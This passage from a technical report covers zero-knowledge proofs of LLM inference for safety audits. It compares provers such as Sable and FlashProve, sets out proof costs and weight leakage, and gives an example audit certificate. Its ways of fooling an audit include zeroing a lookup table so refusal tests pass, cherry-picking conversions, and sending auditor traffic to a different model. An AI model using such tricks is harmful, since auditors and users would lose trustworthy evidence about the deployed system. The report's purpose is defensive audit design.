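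Only the conversion of the BF16 checkpoint still uses floating point. It can round rare ties differently on different hardware, and changing a single weight changes the commitment. If an auditor reruns the conversion and gets a different commitment, the developer was therefore not necessarily dishonest. The published integer weights and tables define the function whether or not the commitments match.

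### Prompts for which the function has no value

The function is undefined when a value would fall outside a range the proof depends on. This can happen if the input to SiLU is too large for its table, if the outputs of attention or of a layer's second half need a shift outside the permitted range, or if a left shift makes a number too large.

Solberg looked for such cases in 3.45 million tokens of real text from WikiText-2, GSM8K and MMLU prompts, and in 160 sequences of 4,096 tokens with less ordinary input: single tokens repeated throughout, random tokens, random digits, random bytes, and repeated phrases of the kind used to hijack a model's instructions. None of these inputs made the function undefined for any of the three Qwen models. An earlier version failed on seven tokens at the start of a prompt in Qwen3-32B and two in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so Solberg added limits on the shifts.

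The real text was less varied than its length suggests. Every GSM8K prompt starts with the same eight worked examples, and a model that reads from left to right computes the same values for them every time. Even if all 3,464 real sequences were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 870 per million requests. For the 32 sequences of hijacking phrases, the limit is about 9%. The scan also left out the tokens the model generates. Solberg notes that an attacker with the weights could search for an input that makes the function undefined.

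For a safety audit, such a failure is fairly harmless if the service returns nothing, since no dangerous answer reaches the user. If the provider instead passed the prompt to a floating-point model, users would get answers from an untested model on the most unusual prompts.

If the developer serves the integer function, Song's objection that the integer model isn't the one that runs no longer applies. But if the weights were secret, a failure on an input where the function is undefined could still leak information about values inside the model, just as a failed proof of a floating-point run can.

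### What a proof takes, and what it reveals

Solberg's prover takes 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B on one GPU with 96 GB of memory. Across three request sizes, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model in Sable's serving engine. Proving takes about 90 times as long as running an FP8 version in SGLang.

Those ratios come from requests with only 16 generated tokens, but they seem about right for longer replies on a busy server. When Sable's engine handles 32 requests at once, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply, it spends about 2.4 seconds of GPU time per request. Proving a request of that length would take about 104 seconds, or 43 times as long.

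If each of the auditor's thousand requests totaled 4,096 tokens, including the reply, generating the proofs would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost \$64 at the public rental price that Solberg cites. The proofs would take up about 132 GiB, and checking them would take about five hours on one processor core. Sable can prove several requests together at a lower price, but only if their prompts and replies have matching lengths, which is rare for refusals.

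An auditor who has the weights could skip the proofs. The function always gives the same output for the same input, so rerunning it and comparing the tokens is a complete check. Rerunning a thousand requests of the same length with short replies would take about half an hour. For an open model, the proof mainly helps people who don't have a suitable GPU.

Proofs are more useful for a closed model, but Sable's would expose the model's weights. The prover commits to an encoded copy of the weights that is twice as long as the original, and any half of the copy can be used to reconstruct the rest. Each proof reveals a few randomly chosen pieces of the copy. By Solberg's calculation, someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could recover every weight. A thousand proofs would reveal about 3.6% of the copy, which is too little to reconstruct the model but still gives away information about it.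 Solberg plans to add a layer that hides the weights but has built only parts of it so far.

### FlashProve and ZK-DeepSeek

FlashProve already hides the weights. It also replaces the network with an integer function that uses tables for the nonlinear steps, but it works in a 64-bit field and uses a commitment that hides the committed data. Making that commitment takes about 39 minutes, and the developer has to make a new one after 688,127 batches of proofs, or about 16 million requests at 24 per batch.

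| | Sable | FlashProve | ZK-DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Longest sequence | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 24 tokens, separate components only |
| One proof covers | A whole reply, with sampling and stopping | One greedy token by default | One component of the network |
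| Proof size | 135 to 346 MiB | About 19 MB | 32 to 36 KB |

Help Net Security reports that proving with FlashProve takes about 72 times as long per GPU as an ordinary FP8 run, and 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested. This is close to Sable's factor of 90 against FP8, although the models and hardware differ. FlashProve's figures include hiding the weights, but they are for much shorter texts. A long system prompt alone could fill FlashProve's 1,024-token window.

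According to Solberg, FlashProve's default setting checks only the token that follows the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but accepts some tokens that are not the greedy choice. If a refusal depends on a near-tie between tokens, this looser check might accept either answer. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and a truncated reply passes as a shorter reply.

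Infobae reports that the proof reveals the network's architecture and that the time taken to generate it could leak information about the weights. Anthropic's researchers verified the protocol's security with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But Help Net Security notes that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs match exactly.

ZK-DeepSeek is much further from being usable. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, it stores and computes everything in 32-bit or 64-bit integers, which expands DeepSeek-V3 from 680 GB to 2.5 TB. Integers this wide should cause little rounding error, but the conversion approximates the rarest weight values because 64-bit integers cover a narrower range than BF16. The paper doesn't compare the integer model's accuracy with the original's.

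The paper also reports timings only for single components. Proving one matrix product for 24 tokens took 204,138 seconds (57 hours). About 95% of that time went into proofs about the weights. The prover can reuse those proofs, so repeating the same product would take roughly two and a half hours. The prover ran on a CPU, and according to the paper, a GPU version should be several orders of magnitude faster. Even then, a service would have to store and move nearly four times as much weight data as DeepSeek-V3 does.

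DeepProve, from Gailly and colleagues, proves whole replies at about 86 tokens per minute for Gemma 3. A developer could serve DeepProve's integer model in the same way, provided the serving program followed every rounding rule.

### What users would notice

Users would get a somewhat weaker model, since Sable's versions lost half a point to two points on the benchmarks Solberg ran. They might also wait longer. Solberg compared three versions of Qwen2.5-32B on the same GPU, using 4,096-token prompts and 512-token replies.

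| Version | One request, tokens per second | 32 requests, tokens per second after the first | 32 requests, wait for first tokens | 32 requests, tokens per second overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 27.5 | 428.5 | 38.8 s | 212.9 |
| FP8 | 25.3 | 542.0 | 14.6 s | 365.7 |
| BF16 | 21.0 | 269.7 | 23.2 s | 195.5 |

For a single request, Sable generates text slightly faster than FP8 and 30% faster than BF16, because its 8-bit weights mean less data to read. With 32 requests, it generates text at 79% of FP8's speed, but that figure, which Solberg's summary gives, excludes the time spent reading the prompts. Including that time, Sable reaches only 58% of FP8's speed, so a provider that switched from FP8 would need about 1.7 times as many GPUs for this kind of work. Sable is slightly faster than BF16, but the BF16 version had room in memory for only about 19 of the 32 requests at a time.

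Better engineering should close some of the gap with FP8. Sable's matrix products run on an older kernel, and its engine processes only two prompts at a time. The mixture-of-experts version needs more work. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many parameters per token as Qwen3-32B, yet Sable generates only 5 tokens per second with it, compared with 27 with Qwen3-32B.

Some prompts are too long to prove. A 32,000-token sequence didn't fit in the memory of Solberg's GPU during proving. The function allows about a million tokens, so a provider could serve long conversations that it can't yet prove. Attestable's prover has a limit of 16,000 tokens, which is one sixteenth of what Google's Gemma 4 31B can read, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

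The other problem is the limited precision of attention. Sable's table stores each exponential as a whole number of 1,024ths, so a token whose score is more than about 7.6 below the highest gets no attention. The loss is negligible in a short text, but a long text can contain thousands of such tokens. Suppose one token has the top score and all the others are 8 lower. Ordinary softmax gives the top token 59% of the attention in a 2,048-token text and only 15% in a 16,384-token one. Sable gives it 100% in both. This is an extreme case, and computing softmax in floating point did not improve Sable's perplexity. But that test used 2,048-token windows, and Solberg doesn't report a long-document benchmark, so the published scores could understate the loss on long prompts.

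### When to repeat the safety tests

Under this proposal, a developer can replace its GPUs or rewrite its kernels without repeating the safety tests, as long as the new setup reproduces the function exactly. Engineers can check this by comparing integers, as Solberg did with Sable's serving engine. A floating-point service can't be checked as simply, because a new kernel normally changes some results.

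Changing the function itself can change the model's behavior, even if the weights came from the same checkpoint. Solberg's recalibration of queries and keys, for instance, raised the Qwen3 models' MMLU scores by up to 3 points. A change that large could also affect refusals, so an auditor should treat a recalibrated model as a new one. A developer that evaluates BF16 checkpoints during training would likewise have to repeat its safety tests after converting the model.

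Some changes require only partial retesting. Solberg's limits on the shifts change a result only where the shift was out of range. Predictions on WikiText-2 and answers to GSM8K were identical with and without the limits. An auditor could accept that argument and test only the few starting tokens that the limits affect.

### Training with the integer arithmetic

Sable's converter starts from a finished checkpoint and doesn't train it further. A developer could instead train with the rounding and tables in place, so that the weights adapt to them. The evidence that this would help is indirect. Light fine-tuning recovered most of the score that BERT lost under Nimbus, and distillation repaired the damage from much cruder substitutions in MPCFormer. Neither result shows what would happen with a chat model of 32 billion parameters.

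If the developer serves the retrained integer model, it no longer matters that its weights differ from the original's. But training aimed at recovering benchmark scores could weaken refusals, so the developer would have to run the safety tests after that training.

### Is any provider doing this?

No provider appears to have announced a public service that runs the exact integer model it proves. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says neither Anthropic nor other laboratories currently plan to use FlashProve. Ticong adds that FlashProve's code repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact. Attestable has announced a prover, but its design keeps the nonlinear steps in floating point, and its launch does not show that a provider serves the proven model to the public.

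Sable comes closest, because Solberg has published the prover and an engine that computes the same function when serving users. A company that hosts open models could try it without exposing secrets. A developer with closed weights would first need a version of Sable that hides them, and would then have to accept a slower and slightly less capable model than a competitor could offer with FP8.

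## What must an audit record so that its findings reach the deployed system?

If the developer doesn't serve the proven model, an auditor can't draw conclusions about users without linking the original weights, the circuit model made from them, the replies in the safety test, and the system that customers use. A proof of inference supplies only part of the evidence for those links.

| Connection | Evidence to record | What a proof of inference covers |
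|---|---|---|
| Developer to original weights | A dated commitment to the checkpoint | Nothing |
| Original weights to circuit weights | A conversion that others can rerun, or a proof of it | Nothing |
| Circuit weights to scales and tables | A digest from an independent registry | That the run used the values behind the digest |
| Circuit model to test replies | The prompts, the replies and their proofs | Everything except the grading |
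| Circuit model to served system | A paired test on the same prompts | Nothing |
| Served system on the test date to served system today | Attestation, logs or repeated checks | Nothing |

The auditor should also record the judge model and its instructions, so that others can repeat the grading.

### From the checkpoint to the circuit model

When the weights are open, the simplest evidence linking the audited integer model to the floating-point model is a conversion that anyone can repeat. Solberg publishes the conversion program, its random seed and its calibration text. Converting Qwen2.5-32B takes under four minutes on one GPU, and two runs produced identical integer models.

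*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary quantized models. It borrows from reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile a program's source code and get a file identical to the published one. In the paper's tests, rebuilding the quantized weights gave identical results across several processor and compiler combinations, but this depended on a compiler setting. In one software release, an 8-bit format also stored blocks of zeros differently on different processors. The record must therefore include the processor type, compiler settings and software version as well as a hash of the weights.

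Rebuilding a random sample of the weights is a poor substitute for rebuilding all of them. If someone has altered $m$ of $N$ blocks, the number of blocks to check grows as $N/m$. Finding at least one of 100 altered blocks among a billion, with 95% probability, takes about 30 million checks. Each check also needs the block's original weights, and if a single hash covers the whole file, the auditor must download all of it to authenticate them. The paper therefore recommends a full rebuild wherever possible.

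If the weights are secret, the developer has to prove the conversion instead. For plain rounding, this takes one small check per weight. For example, if the original weight is 0.30078125, or 154/512, and the scale is 1/64, the developer would claim the integer 19, which stands for 152/512. The proof has to show that the difference, 2/512, is no more than half a step, or 4/512. Sable's converter also rotates the weight matrices and folds normalization constants into them before rounding, so a proof would have to cover those matrix products too. The developer would need to produce the proof only once per release.

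Solberg's proofs do not cover the conversion. They also assume that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127, since larger values could make sums wrap around. Anyone can check this if the weights are open, but the developer of a closed model would have to prove it. Solberg estimates that this would take about 33 billion table lookups, or about 5% of the lookups in a single proof for a 16,384-token sequence, but has not built the check.

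### Who fixes the scales and tables?

Sable's weight commitment doesn't include the scales, shifts, biases or lookup tables. A second digest covers those. Solberg requires a registry, which publishes both values with the model.

If the developer supplied the second digest itself, it could leave the committed weights alone and fill the SiLU table with zeros. The second half of every layer would add nothing to the running sum, and the model would probably write nonsense, which would pass a refusal test. Every proof would still be valid, because the run did use the table the digest was computed from.

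A developer could also cheat using only genuine conversions. Kaya found that small changes in rounding can move a model's compliance rate by several points. Suppose a developer converts its model 20 times, calibrating on a different text each time, and the compliance rates vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. The developer could submit the conversion with the lowest rate, which would on average be about 3.7 points below the mean.

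If the registry entry predates the auditor's choice of prompts, the developer can't pick a conversion to suit those prompts, but it can still pick the one that did best on its own safety tests. The auditor could prevent this by choosing the calibration text and random seed. A paired test would also help reveal a circuit model that is safer than the served one.

If the model is open, anyone can recompute both values, so the registry requires little trust. If the model is closed, outsiders can still check the tables of standard functions such as the exponential, but the scales depend on the secret weights. To check the scales, someone other than the developer needs enough access to rerun the calibration.

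The auditor must also turn each prompt into tokens itself. Sable's proof concerns token numbers, and a server that chose them could run a slightly different prompt from the one the auditor wrote.

### Is the served system still the one that was tested?

For a paired test, the auditor needs replies from the served system. It's safer to collect them through ordinary customer accounts, because a provider that recognizes an auditor's traffic could send it to a different model.

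Providers also change their systems for legitimate reasons. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on coding services, argues that existing tests either flag honest providers after an authorized change or miss models derived from the claimed one. Its method tests whether any single configuration on a list of authorized ones, which specifies their number formats, explains all the evidence. The method aims to keep the chance of a false accusation below a chosen limit for every configuration on the list, however many queries the auditor makes. Its guarantee of catching a substitute applies only if the substitute differs enough from every listed configuration.

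A service can pass such a test while its refusals differ from those in the audit, because two authorized configurations may refuse different prompts. The auditor should therefore run a paired test for each configuration on the list.

An auditor with more access can check the service more closely later. In *VeriLLM* (2025), verifiers who have the weights rerun parts of the model and apply statistical tests to its internal values. They use thresholds from honest full-precision runs to catch a server that secretly uses 8-bit arithmetic. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) requires much less access. A trusted auditor holds secret verification material and examines only the summaries of the model's reasoning that users see. But the paper notes that models from the same family can differ subtly, and that a provider can obscure the differences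 with prompts or by editing the output. A change of number format would probably be even harder to detect from these summaries than a switch between related models.

### An example certificate

Suppose a fictional developer, Alder, serves a chat model in FP8 and proves a 16-bit integer version of it. The auditor's certificate might contain these entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Circuit model | W16A16; weight commitment 7f3a…; digest of scales and tables c41e…; in the registry since 2 November 2026 |
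| Conversion | Proof of conversion from the checkpoint with commitment 90bd… |
| Served system | FP8 weights and activations; serving software 3.2; system prompt digest 5e08…; greedy decoding |
| Proven test | Circuit model complied with 500 of 10,000 jailbreak prompts; all proofs valid |
| Fidelity measure | Verdict of a named judge model on the complete reply: complied or not |
| Input set and sample size | 3,000 prompts, drawn at random from the 10,000 |
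| Disagreement rate | 12 verdicts (0.4%): only the served system complied in 8, only the circuit model in 4 |
| Baseline | 9 of 3,000 verdicts differed between two runs of the served system |
| Date of paired test | 1 to 3 December 2026 |

The last five rows are the fidelity statement. The 8 prompts on which only the served system complied put the share of such prompts in the whole set at no more than about 0.48%, with 95% confidence. Adding this to the circuit model's 5%, by the bound on paired disagreements, justifies a sentence about the served system:

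> In the configuration tested from 1 to 3 December 2026, Alder's FP8 service would comply with at most about 5.5% of the jailbreak prompts in this set, as graded by the named judge.

If the circuit model complied with 150 of the 3,000 sampled prompts, the served system complied with 154, and that count alone would put an upper limit of just under 6% on the served system's compliance rate. The proofs therefore tighten the limit only a little. Their larger benefit is that they apply to a fixed model, so if Alder later switches from FP8 to another format, the auditor can keep the 10,000 proofs and repeat only the 3,000 comparisons.

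Without the fidelity statement, the certificate would justify only this:

> The integer model with commitment 7f3a… complied with 500 of these 10,000 jailbreak prompts.

Alder's customers never use that model, and its behaviour could be far from that of the FP8 service.

### ZKMLOps, a proposed workflow

Scaramuzza and colleagues organize much of this evidence into a workflow called ZKMLOps, named after MLOps, the practice of running machine-learning systems in production. In their example, a bank must show an auditing company that its credit scores come from an approved model, without revealing the model.

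1. A software architect and a machine-learning engineer write a specification. It names the purpose of the audit, the model and the stage under audit, the proof protocol, the protocol's properties, and the reasons for any compromise.
2. The software computes one hash over the compiled circuit, the calibration data, the converted weights and the lookup tables. Recalibrating the model changes the hash, and earlier proofs no longer apply.
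3. The bank proves that the committed circuit produced each score, and that the input came from a set the regulator had approved.
4. The auditor checks the proofs, then the rest of the evidence, including evidence about the running service, before issuing a certificate.

The published tests used small models. Proving took 0.74 seconds for a credit model with 7,800 parameters, and verification took 0.15 seconds. For the largest network, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, proving took about 7.8 seconds. Scaramuzza and colleagues did not test a language model, and they leave industry trials to future work.

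Quantization in current tools reportedly introduces a relative error of up to 0.1%, and the workflow requires the architect to check that this is below the relevant regulatory threshold. If it isn't, the developer can use finer scales or prove a separate error bound. Even a 0.1% error can reverse a decision near a cutoff. If the bank approves loans at a score of 0.600 or higher, that error could turn 0.6003 into 0.5997. The specification has no field for the measured error, so an auditor who adopts the workflow should add one.

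Scaramuzza and colleagues also warn that a dishonest bank could keep proving the audited model while running another. They suggest three remedies:

- **Attestation.** Secure hardware vouches for the software that is running. A flaw in the hardware can defeat it.
- **Signed logs.** The service records which model files it loads.
- **A hash chain.** The service links a hash of every input and output into a chain tied to the audited model, so it can't change its records later.

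An auditor could pick entries from the hash chain and demand proofs for them. This works if the bank serves the circuit model itself, which should be easy for a small credit model. Even an honest provider would often fail this check if it served a language model in floating point, because its replies would seldom match the integer model's at every token.

### Which configuration must a developer disclose?

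Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them. Developers that sign the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commit to drawing up documentation for each model, keeping it up to date, and giving relevant information to companies that plan to build the model into their own systems. That documentation would be a natural place to record the number formats in which the model was tested and is served.

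The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls model evaluations integral to a model's entire lifecycle. It also states that its chapter on models that pose systemic risk is relevant only to providers of those models and "not AI systems", although it asks the providers to assess risks in context. The distinction between models and systems matters for an audit record because a hidden prompt or a sampling rule belongs to the served system and may not appear in a description of the model.

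Ferrara cites the AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, as examples of rules that increasingly rely on model evaluations. Ferrara proposes requiring every evaluation to name the deployed configuration, and describes this as a small request that is easy to meet. Ferrara evidently doesn't think existing rules already ensure it.

A format label may not be enough. In the cases Ferrara examined, nominal precision understated a model's compression by a factor of 3 to 14. An evaluation should therefore identify the exact files, as Alder's certificate does with its commitments. Naming both configurations shows that the tested and served models differ, but not whether they behave differently. The rule would be more useful if it also required a disagreement rate between the two.

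Ferrara also wants evaluations to include open-ended writing in several languages. The prompts for a paired test need the same variety. If Alder's auditor had compared the two models only on English jailbreaks, the 0.4% disagreement rate would not show how often they disagree when a Portuguese speaker asks for advice about a tenant.
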